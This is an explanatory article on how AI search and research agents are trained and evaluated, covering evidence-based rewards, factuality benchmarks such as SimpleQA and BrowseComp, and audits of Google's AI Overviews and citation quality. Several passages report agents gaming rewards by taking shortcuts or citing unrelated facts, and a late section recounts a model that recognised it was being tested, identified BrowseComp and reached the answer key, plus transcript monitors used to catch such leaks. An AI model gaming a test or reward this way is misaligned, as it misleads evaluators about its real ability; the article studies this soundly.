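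Such a reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for hallucinations. Deducting a point for every answer that fails to match, as in R1-Searcher's exact-match experiment, would not help, because "I don't know" would lose the point too.

Many useful questions have no single correct answer. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several research agents on three benchmarks that call for long, cited reports. Search-R1 averaged 19.9 out of 100. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, averaged 43.3 with ordinary retrieval and no special research training. Some of the gap comes from the different underlying models, and a system trained to answer in a few words will naturally write a poor report.

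Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, found that rewarding agents only for correct answers can teach them shortcuts, even on questions with one answer. They used 2,234 synthetic questions, each made by following a path through a network of linked facts and hiding the names along it. A question might describe a person only by an employer, a birthplace and a prize. An agent can often find the answer from one or two of these clues and ignore the rest.

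Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on successful runs by a stronger model, then trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. With the 64,000 tokens of context allowed in training, GRPO raised the 30-billion-parameter agent's score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, from 12.2 to 16.0 per cent. With 128,000 tokens, GRPO lowered the score from 20.5 to 18.9 per cent. At this longer length, GRPO lowered scores in four of the eight combinations of model and benchmark tested.

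Searches and page visits per run fell during most of this training. The agents tended to settle on an answer that fitted the last few clues without checking the others. Zhang and colleagues point out that this strategy can maximise the reward when context is short but does badly on questions that need careful checking.

### Rewarding the chain of evidence

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to reward the agent for evidence as well as for the answer. Before training, a language model breaks each question into statements that each contain a single fact, with placeholders for the hidden names. The perfume question would become "Curious is a women's fragrance by singer X" and "X was born in Y". After each attempt, a judge model checks every statement in three steps:

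1. The agent's final response must name everything that the statement leaves hidden, here the singer and the town.
2. The pages that the response cites must support the completed statement.
3. The statement must connect to the final answer through other supported statements.

The third step stops the agent from collecting credit with facts that are true but have nothing to do with its answer. The total reward is

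reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share of statements satisfied / highest share in the group)

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Suppose the model makes two attempts at a question with ten statements and both reach the right answer, but one satisfies eight statements and the other four. A right-or-wrong reward gives each attempt an advantage of zero. The new reward gives them 1 and 0.85, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1 and −1. Training therefore discourages the poorly evidenced attempt although its answer is correct.

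With this reward, the 30-billion-parameter agent scored 24.8 per cent on BrowseComp at the longer context length, nearly six points more than with GRPO alone. Both agents improved on their starting scores on all four benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also examined BrowseComp questions that every version of the larger agent had answered correctly:

| 30-billion-parameter agent | Pages cited | Statements supported | Supported and connected to the answer |
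|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| With a right-or-wrong reward | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| With the evidence reward added | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

These questions contained 10.1 statements on average. As expected, the last agent did best on a measure close to its own reward. The decline in the second row is more informative because it shows that training for correct answers left the agent with less evidence for them. Even the best agent established only about half of the facts in questions it got right.

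The agent's performance depended on the details of the reward. When the researchers dropped the connection check, the 4-billion-parameter agent's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5 to 15.1 per cent, because it learned to satisfy statements with unrelated names. When they gave credit for evidence to wrong answers as well as right ones, the score fell to 13.3 per cent, lower than before reinforcement learning. They also had to count no more than 20 cited pages, so that the agent could not gain by citing everything it found.

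The researchers manually checked the decisions of the judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, on ten runs. They agreed with it on 97.7 per cent of 128 hidden names and 95.1 per cent of 164 statements. All ten runs came from the agent before reinforcement learning, so the check doesn't show whether the judge stays accurate once an agent has been trained against it. The judge also reads all the cited pages together, so a citation can be attached to the wrong sentence without affecting the reward if another cited page supports the statement.

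### Rewards for whole reports

The statements in *Chaining the Evidence* come from the structure of its synthetic questions. An open request, such as a summary of how consulting firms invest in AI, has no such structure. A common solution is to have a language model write a rubric, a list of what a good report should contain, and have a judge score the report on each item. Zhu and colleagues argue that a model given only the request may miss important points or include items that no source can support.

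DeepRubric instead gathers evidence before writing the research question. A language model takes a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, divides it into narrower questions and finds documents that help to answer each. It then divides these questions further, up to three levels below the topic. The resulting tree averages about 39 end points. The model picks around five of them and uses them to write one research question and about seven criteria for judging a report on it. Each factual criterion comes with supporting documents, while others require the report to make a comparison or draw a conclusion.

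The judge, a smaller Qwen model, scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the rubric score is a weighted average. The full reward has four parts:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

For the citation part, the judge checks every claim in the report. A claim scores 1 if its sources fully support it, two-thirds if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't support it or if it needs a source and has none. The average of these scores makes up 60 per cent of the citation part. The rest depends on whether the cited sources exist among the search results, whether the citations are spread evenly through the text, and whether there are at least six different ones.

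Only 12 per cent of the total reward therefore depends directly on whether sources support the claims that cite them. The agent can earn another 10 per cent by making six tool calls. Rewarding quantity may help early in training, when a model searches and cites too little, but it also encourages the model to pad a report that needs only three sources.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples that GPT-5.1 had written for 200 questions, then used reinforcement learning (GRPO) with rubric rewards on the remaining 8,864. The average score on the three report benchmarks rose from 40.6 for the original model with search tools to 60.8 after fine-tuning and 68.3 after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating a stronger model. OpenAI Deep Research, a commercial agent, had nearly the same average, 68.6, but did better on the most open-ended benchmark.

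DR Tulu, an open agent built on the same model with rubrics that change during training, averaged 68.2. Its training took 9,700 GPU-hours, compared with 750 for DeepRubric. Part of this difference is because DeepRubric used a local document collection instead of live search, and the two projects also used different processors. The number of practice runs is a fairer measure, at about 72,000 for DeepRubric and 486,000 for DR Tulu.

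In shorter training runs with the same questions, rubrics from the evidence tree led to an average score of 67.1. The average was 64.8 with rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone, and 63.3 with rubrics written from the question and search results.

To test the rubrics, the researchers took 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each, such as a name, a date or a "not". With the tree-based rubrics, the judge failed to score the original above the altered version in 6.1 per cent of cases. With rubrics based on a search for the question, it failed in 13.2 per cent. This test was easier than the judge's task in training, because each altered report contained several errors and only had to score lower than the original. Each report was judged on about seven criteria, so a single false claim about something they didn't cover could leave the rubric score unchanged.

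After a second pass through the roughly 9,000 questions, the average was slightly lower, at 68.1. When the researchers doubled the number of questions and trained for about as long, the average reached 69.4.

### Where people still judge, and what developers publish

None of these five projects rewards an agent based on people's comparisons of its answers. People contribute indirectly. For instance, crowdworkers helped write HotpotQA's questions, and a starting model may already have been trained on human preferences. In DeepRubric, one model writes the questions and criteria, GPT-5.1 revises over 90% of them, and a third model scores the reports. If all three models overlook the same problem, no part of this process will correct it.

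People still check the results, on a small scale. Zhu and colleagues had three experienced researchers compare 30 pairs of reports by DeepRubric and DR Tulu without knowing which system wrote which. On factual support, the majority preferred DeepRubric in 15 pairs and DR Tulu in 7, with 8 ties. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13 per cent of the time. Overall preference was closer, at 12 to 8. Zhu and colleagues describe the comparison only as a check that human opinion points in the same direction as the automatic scores.

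Companies took part in several of these projects. Researchers at Google contributed to Search-R1, most of the ReSearch team works at the Chinese company Baichuan, and *Chaining the Evidence* involved Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models. All three teams published their code, so others can inspect their methods, but the code does not show whether the companies train their own products the same way.

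Developers vary in how much they disclose about their finished agents. DR Tulu's developers released its weights, training data and code. WebExplorer, another agent in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, is available to download, but without its training data or code. Zhang and colleagues class OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-v3.1, GLM-4.6 and Tongyi DeepResearch as agents trained on proprietary data. These agents scored between 30.0 and 49.7 per cent on BrowseComp, while Zhang and colleagues' own best agent scored 24.8 per cent. Without the data, outside researchers cannot tell how much of that lead comes from better questions, larger models or a different reward.

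## Testing whether the answers are true

A system can learn to earn a high reward without becoming more accurate, so developers need to test separately whether its answers are true. Nakano and colleagues tested WebGPT on two existing sets of short questions: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and TriviaQA, which is drawn from trivia websites.

### Early results

On TruthfulQA, people judged whether each of WebGPT's answers was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The largest WebGPT system's answers were true 75 per cent of the time and both true and informative 54 per cent of the time, so 21 per cent were true but uninformative. These include the roughly 3 per cent of answers that were left empty because the researchers cut answers to 50 tokens and dropped any unfinished sentence.

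WebGPT gave true answers, and answers that were both true and informative, more often than GPT-3 at every size, but less often than people. The combined measure is more useful because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing. With one of its two prompts, the largest GPT-3 model answered "I have no comment" to 49 per cent of the questions. Nakano and colleagues also found that the share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size for WebGPT but not for GPT-3. People graded WebGPT but an automated metric graded GPT-3, so small differences between their scores mean little.

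For TriviaQA, the researchers used the cloned model without best-of-n sampling and blocked trivia websites. WebGPT writes paragraphs, so they fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3 on 256 questions to extract short answers from WebGPT's text. They fine-tuned another copy on the same questions without that text. UnitedQA-E, an earlier system, had been trained on far more TriviaQA questions.

| System | All questions | Question also in TriviaQA's training set | Neither question nor answer in the training set |
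|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 58.7% | 75.9% | 39.0% |
| GPT-3 with WebGPT's text | 69.5% | 86.3% | 52.4% |
| UnitedQA-E | 68.9% | 89.3% | 44.3% |

Browsing raised accuracy by about 11 points overall and by 13 points on the questions in the last column. UnitedQA-E did best on the repeated questions but fell well behind WebGPT on the new ones, even though the two systems' overall scores are almost equal.

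### Why support did not bring truth

GopherCite scored only slightly better on TruthfulQA than Gopher, its underlying model. Menick and colleagues counted 22.2 per cent of its answers as both truthful and informative, compared with 21.2 per cent for Gopher without documents. The share of truthful answers fell from 31.0 to 22.4 per cent, while the share of informative ones rose from 82.2 to 96.9 per cent. GopherCite gave a definite answer to nearly every question, and most of those answers were false.

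Raters found 59.3 per cent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, which was the researchers' own standard. At least 37 per cent of all the answers therefore met that standard but failed TruthfulQA's.

A document can support a false claim, as with the Red Bull slogan, but raters caught some cases. When asked what the lines on your palm mean, GopherCite answered "It means you are a heartless pig" and cited a humorous article. Raters marked the answer implausible and unsupported.

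WebGPT's better result may be partly due to how it treated sources. Its raters judged how trustworthy each reference was, whereas GopherCite's developers gave their model the documents Google returned, regardless of where they came from. WebGPT still sometimes quoted unreliable pages. The two systems also used different underlying models, searches and graders, so comparing their TruthfulQA scores does not isolate the effect of better sources.

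### Short questions with one answer

To test whether an answer is true, separately from whether the system's sources support it, a grader needs a reference answer that does not come from those sources. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI set of 4,326 questions with short reference answers. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the reference answer is Michio Sugeno.

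Each question must have a single answer that will not change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so the question has to ask which city or which company. The writers tried each question on four OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong. A second person then answered it independently, and the researchers dropped it if the two answers disagreed.

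As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Inspection showed that 15 of these were grading mistakes and 13 were the third person's own errors. The remaining 28 came from faults in the questions or reference answers, so Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of the questions have such faults. Some questions were ambiguous, and for others, reputable sources disagreed. For example, Wikipedia and history.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

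A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The usual summary is the F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, this simplifies to

F = 2C / (N + A)

The F-score partly accounts for abstention, but it still rewards guessing. An additional attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 38 per cent therefore gains by guessing even when it has only a one-in-five chance of being right. Wei and colleagues suggest instead giving one point for a correct answer, none for no attempt and a penalty for a wrong answer. The last column below shows three of their 2024 results rescored with a one-point penalty.

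| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | −5.4 |

GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but does much worse when the scoring penalizes wrong answers. The right penalty, like GopherCite's threshold for declining to answer, depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

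A model can abstain well only if it has some measure of how likely its answers are to be correct. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found that the models consistently overstated it. Asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared gave a better measure. For o1-preview, that frequency was close to the probability that the answer was correct.

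### Repairing the test

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found that SimpleQA had a few bad answers and also too many questions of the same kind. For example, 119 questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and nearly a third of all the answers were dates. A model could therefore gain several points by learning one narrow kind of fact. The researchers removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and types of answer, checked for conflicting sources and kept 1,000 questions.

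They also changed how the grader treats numbers. The original grader required every significant digit to match, so it marked an answer of 8,333 United Nations volunteers wrong when the reference was 8,282. The new reference accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. If a response lists several possible answers without choosing one, the new grader counts it as not attempted, so listing guesses doesn't raise a model's score.

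When models answered from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score in this 2025 test, at 55.6, and GPT-5 scored 52.3. Claude Opus 4 scored only 28.3 because it attempted 35.5 per cent of the questions. It answered 54.1 per cent of those correctly, about the same share as GPT-5. Models with search tools scored almost perfectly, so Haas and colleagues recommend the set only for testing memory.

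SimpleQA can still identify search products that perform badly. A developer can also run the questions with and without search, as Nakano and colleagues did with TriviaQA, to see how much search helps. But to compare strong search agents, developers need questions that a quick search cannot answer.

### Facts that are hard to find

BrowseComp, also from OpenAI, contains 1,266 such questions. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote questions with short, easily checked answers and confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve them. To find the person a question describes, an agent might have to search through thousands of candidates, but a reader can check a proposed name against each clue.

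*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test of the same type, requires each question to have only one possible answer. This is difficult to guarantee because the question writer starts with someone who fits the clues and cannot check everyone else. The grader may therefore occasionally reject an answer that fits just as well.

Scores on BrowseComp have risen quickly. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' comparison scored at most 49.7 per cent. Steel.dev, which compiles published results, now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first with 92.2 per cent and GPT-6 Astra second. It also cites a table in which Sol scores 90.4 per cent, slightly below Claude Opus 5 at 90.8 per cent. LLM Reference, another compilation, lists the open-weight model Kimi K3 at 91.2 per cent, but that figure comes from the model's developer and nobody has independently reproduced it.

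These scores are too close together to rank the models. If a model's true accuracy is 91 per cent, chance can move its score on 1,266 questions by about 1.6 points in either direction. The test set-up can change the score by more than that. In its own run in August 2026, OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, measured 89.0 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, for Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of search.

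Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that one model's BrowseComp score can vary with its setup. Accuracy rose substantially on the hardest questions when Anthropic increased the limit on text processed per question from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A version in which one copy of the model delegated research to others scored nearly three points higher than the best single agent. Readers can therefore learn little from a BrowseComp score without knowing the search tool, the token limit and the number of agents.

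BrowseComp also leaves out much of what a research agent does, since an agent can stop as soon as it finds the one right answer. DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 prompts that Anthropic also used, requires complete lists, so an agent loses marks for missing items. Neither set tests whether a long report is accurate. Wei and colleagues say SimpleQA doesn't either, and they leave open whether models that answer short questions accurately also write accurate long answers.

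### Google's AI Overviews

Most people get cited answers from consumer products, whose settings and search tools may differ from those in developers' tests. At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi ran SimpleQA's questions through Google and checked the AI Overviews. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the more complex questions, and another 4,326 in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

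According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85 to 91 per cent. With this many searches, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the increase. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37 to 56 per cent. Combining the figures gives:

| Out of 100 searches | October 2025 | February 2026 |
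|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully backed by the links | 54 | 40 |
| Correct but not fully backed | 31 | 51 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

From October to February, the share of Google's answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that a reader could confirm by following the links fell from 63% to 44%. The first row multiplies these two shares for each month.

Some errors occurred because Google found the right page but misread it. In one Overview, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. In another, it linked to a tourism site but named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. A third Overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum, based on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Better search might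 have helped in that case.

Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains incorrect information and does not reflect what people search for. The first objection has some merit, since faults in about 3 per cent of the questions could lower even a perfect system's score by about three points. The true rate may be higher. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12 per cent, while resolving ambiguities and conflicts between sources. But 12 per cent is probably too high for the whole set, because they had already selected for harder questions, and models often seem to fail a question when its reference answer is wrong. Faulty reference answers could account for a good part of the 9 per cent of answers marked wrong in February, but they cannot easily explain why the links supported fewer of the correct answers than before.

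The second objection matters most when people apply the error rate to all of Google. SimpleQA's writers chose questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so ordinary searches probably produce fewer errors. The Indian Express carried an estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than 5 trillion searches a year. That is about 570 million searches an hour, and a 9 per cent error rate would give 51 million wrong answers. The calculation assumes that every search produces an Overview. If the share is 13.7 per cent, as Xu and colleagues found for trending queries, the estimate drops to about 7 million, which still relies on SimpleQA's error rate.

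One way to answer Google's objection is to start from questions that users care about. For one of its tests, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) chose questions that reflected the interests of many users and had answers in Wikipedia. It then kept only the questions that were difficult for models, so part of the objection still applies. A test meant to estimate everyday accuracy needs a random sample of real queries, including easy ones.

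### When a model is the judge

Oumi used its own model, HallOumi, to check the answers, and that model can make mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a share e of correct answers and wrongly accepts the same share of incorrect ones. If the true accuracy is a, the judge reports

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If e is 5 per cent, a reported accuracy of 85 per cent means a true accuracy of about 89 per cent, and a reported 91 per cent means about 96 per cent. The judge understates both results, but the reported improvement of 6 points is close to the true improvement of about 7. A change between two rounds is therefore more trustworthy than either figure alone, provided the judge is equally reliable in both.

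That condition is less certain for the links. Comparing a short answer with a reference is fairly simple, but to decide whether a web page fully supports an answer, the judge must read the page and check each detail. If Gemini 3 wrote longer answers than Gemini 2, the judge would have more details that it could find unsupported. Human checks of a random sample from each round would show whether this happened.

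Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA's grader this way. They read 300 graded answers, 100 for each of the three grades, and disagreed with only two of the grades. Haas and colleagues looked for harder cases by grading the same answers ten times and reading those where the grades varied most. These included roughly correct answers, indirect refusals and answers that corrected something in the question. Developers can use random samples to measure how often a grader is wrong and inconsistently graded answers to learn why.

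Google's system can also give different Overviews for the same search, even seconds apart, so a test that runs each search only once may miss an error that the next user sees. Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results.

### Journalists check the news

For some subjects, experts can judge answers directly. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent, and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent.

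The 45 per cent figure counts failings such as missing context as well as errors, so it is not an error rate. The 20 per cent figure is closer to what Oumi measured, but the tests were very different. News changes quickly, and an assistant can be wrong by repeating something that was true last month. A longer answer also contains more claims, any of which may be wrong.

The study expanded on one the BBC published alone in February 2025, in which BBC journalists found significant problems in 51 per cent of answers. The larger study covered many more broadcasters and languages, so the drop from 51 to 45 per cent is weak evidence of improvement. Developers have since replaced the models that both studies tested.

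### When the answers are online

An agent with web access can answer a test question by finding a page that discusses the test. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that papers, leaderboards, logs and repeated evaluations increasingly expose BrowseComp's questions and answers.

Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 for this reason. An improved detection system flagged 11 problems in the multi-agent run that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those problems. The model still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. In the best single-agent run, the new system found three cases that the original had missed. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent.

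pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* summarises Anthropic's account of the multi-agent run. Most of the leaks came from ordinary public material, such as papers and blog posts. In two runs, however, the model inferred that it might be taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and reached the answer key.

Even if Anthropic had marked all 11 problems wrong, the multi-agent score would have fallen by less than a point. The two runs are more worrying as a sign of what other agents might do, because a developer who looks only at final answers cannot tell such runs from successful research. More capable agents may also find leaks that nobody thought to block.

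Anthropic took careful precautions against leaked answers when testing on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. It blocked certain sites in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. A second model read every transcript and flagged any run that seemed to have found the answer in material about the test. People then reviewed the flagged runs and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. Reviewing transcripts is more flexible than WebGPT's rule against pages that share ten words with the question, but it relies on the second model to recognise a leak. Anthropic later improved its detection system and found three cases on this test, too, that the first version had missed.

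Researchers can also replace the live web with a fixed collection of documents. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* identifies 232 BrowseComp questions answerable from English Wikipedia alone, and has agents search only Wikipedia. Every agent then searches the same pages, which include no blog posts about the benchmark, and other researchers can repeat the test. However, this setup removes much of the difficulty of real browsing, including the need to choose between good and bad websites.

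Even when a test uses a fixed collection of pages, a model can still give answers it learned in training. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu gave models BrowseComp questions but no search tools, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5 per cent correctly. The result does not show whether the model had seen leaked answers or had learned the facts from ordinary pages, but in either case it did not need to search for those answers.

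The researchers then let the models search an index stripped of every document that supported the answers. MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0 per cent, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 25.5 to 2.3 per cent. The drop suggests that on many questions the models were using search to confirm an answer they already had. This is not necessarily a fault, because it can be sensible to doubt a remembered answer when no page confirms it.

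To measure actual searching, the team wrote 335 new questions, called LiveBrowseComp. Each depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the question was written, taken from sources such as film databases and earthquake catalogues. The researchers left out prominent events, which models are more likely to have learned about. These questions lose their value as newer models train on later text, so researchers have to keep writing new ones, and scores on different editions are not directly comparable.

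## Testing whether citations support the claims

When Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews in February 2026, more than half of the correct answers cited links that did not fully support them. Accuracy tests do not detect this, so researchers measure citations separately. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined two such measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*.

### Citation recall and precision

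Liu and colleagues split an answer into sentences and set aside those that need no source, such as a question to the user. Every sentence about the outside world needs one, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that seems obvious to one reader may be news to another. WebGPT's raters, by contrast, could accept common knowledge without a reference. The measures are:

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / sentences that need a source

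citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

A sentence has full support if a reader would agree with it after adding "According to the cited pages" in front. For precision, a citation counts if it supports the whole sentence by itself. A citation that supports only part of the sentence also counts if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. For example, a sentence saying that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol might cite one page for each benefit, and both citations would count.

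Suppose an answer has five sentences that need sources, and six citations, A to F:

| Sentence | Citations | What the pages support | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | The whole sentence | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | B and C | Half of the sentence each | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | D | The whole sentence | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | E | Half of the sentence | No | 0 |
| 5 | F | Nothing in the sentence | No | 0 |

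Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60 per cent. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67 per cent. If the system left out citation F, precision would rise to 80 per cent and recall would stay the same, although the reader would be no better informed. A system that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is 63 per cent here.

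Neither measure tests whether the cited page is right.

### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues audited four commercial engines that wrote cited answers. In February and March 2023 they sent 1,450 queries to each, ranging from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Some were ELI5 questions, which the researchers sent as soon as they appeared on Reddit, before a search engine could index the thread. Thirty-four crowdworkers judged the answers and also rated how helpful they seemed.

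| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat often gave no citations, which lowers the average recall considerably. The other three engines average 65 per cent. Recall was also higher for Google queries with a short factual answer (63.4 per cent) than for the Oxford essay questions (44.3 per cent), which web pages rarely answer directly.

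The engines with more precise citations tended to be rated less helpful. The correlation is −0.96, but it is calculated from four averages that differ by less than 0.3 points on the helpfulness scale. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying from sources explains the correlation. Bing Chat kept closest to the wording of its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was not very useful.

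### Tracing a news excerpt to its source

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify where a passage came from. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

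The graders checked whether the tool had the right article, publisher and web address. They marked an answer completely incorrect if all three were wrong or missing, and partially incorrect if some were right and others wrong. They marked it "correct but incomplete" if the details it gave were right but something was missing.

The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The error rate ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3, whose 200 answers included 154 links to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

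The broken links are a serious fault in any setting, since a reader cannot check a page that does not exist. But the 60 per cent error rate is for tracing excerpts, which few people use a search tool to do, and not for everyday questions. The test also did not check whether the claims in an ordinary answer match the pages it cites. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, and in those cases it was often best for the tool to decline to answer. The researchers ran each excerpt only once per tool, and the companies have since released newer models.

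### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues compared claims in AI Overviews with the cited pages. Of their 55,393 searches, 7,583 produced an Overview. They downloaded the cited pages and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each Overview into single factual claims. They could check 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews, and used the same model to label each claim.

| Result | Share of claims | Example |
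|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page reports |
| Loosely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m.; a cited page gives that time for 2025 |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film; one cited page gives 2023 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; a cited page says it only loops around |
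| Not found | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS; no cited page mentions AXS |

The cited text did not support 11.0 per cent of the claims. It did not mention 7.0 per cent, and contradicted or disagreed about another 4.1 per cent. Google says that Overviews generally don't hallucinate the way other language model products might, but a reader who sees only the summary can't tell when it contradicts its own source.

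Xu and colleagues' test is more lenient than citation recall. Grok compared each claim with every page the Overview cited, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence did not count against Google. It also accepted loose support, such as a time from the previous year in the Oscars example.

Even so, the researchers treat 11 per cent as an upper limit, for three reasons:

- **Social media.** They did not download pages from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which account for about 14 per cent of the citations. Many of the failed claims came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported every one of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent.
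- **Live information.** A weather forecast could change between the search and the download. Only 48.2 per cent of claims in the climate category had support, mostly for this reason. School closures caused similar trouble.
- **Paywalls.** For 262 pages, the researchers could read only the headline and opening paragraphs.

Excluding queries about live information, support ranged from 85.9 to 94.8 per cent across the other 18 subject categories and was highest for health.

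### From faulty claims to faulty answers

Only 41.9 per cent of the Overviews had support for every claim. WashU (2026), the university's summary of the audit, describes this figure as probably conservative, since the missing pages affect it too. It is much lower than the 89 per cent of claims with support because a typical Overview contains 12 claims, and one failure is enough. If a share *e* of claims lacks support and the failures are independent, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one is

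1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Share of claims at fault | 5 claims | 12 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (contradicted) | 13% | 28% | 75% |
| 5.3% (if social media pages supported every doubtful claim) | 24% | 48% | 93% |
| 11.0% (all unsupported claims) | 44% | 75% | 99.7% |

If faults were independent, 75 per cent of 12-claim Overviews would contain at least one. Across Overviews of all lengths, 58 per cent did. The figure is lower partly because short Overviews are more often faultless, but faults also cluster. In 205 Overviews, or one in 37, fewer than half of the claims had support. With independent faults, this would happen in about one 12-claim Overview in 11,000. Some of the clustering comes from the measurement, because one outdated forecast or missing page can make many claims in the same Overview fail.

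The last column shows why long reports are hard to get right. If sources contradicted only 2.7 per cent of a research agent's claims, three-quarters of its 50-claim reports would still contain at least one contradicted claim.

### Do Overviews cite better or worse sources?

A page can support a claim and still be unreliable, and two audits had conflicting findings about the quality of the sources that AI search chooses. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI search cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than traditional search. Xu and colleagues found that sites cited in Overviews were more credible on average than the other links on the same results page, scoring 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

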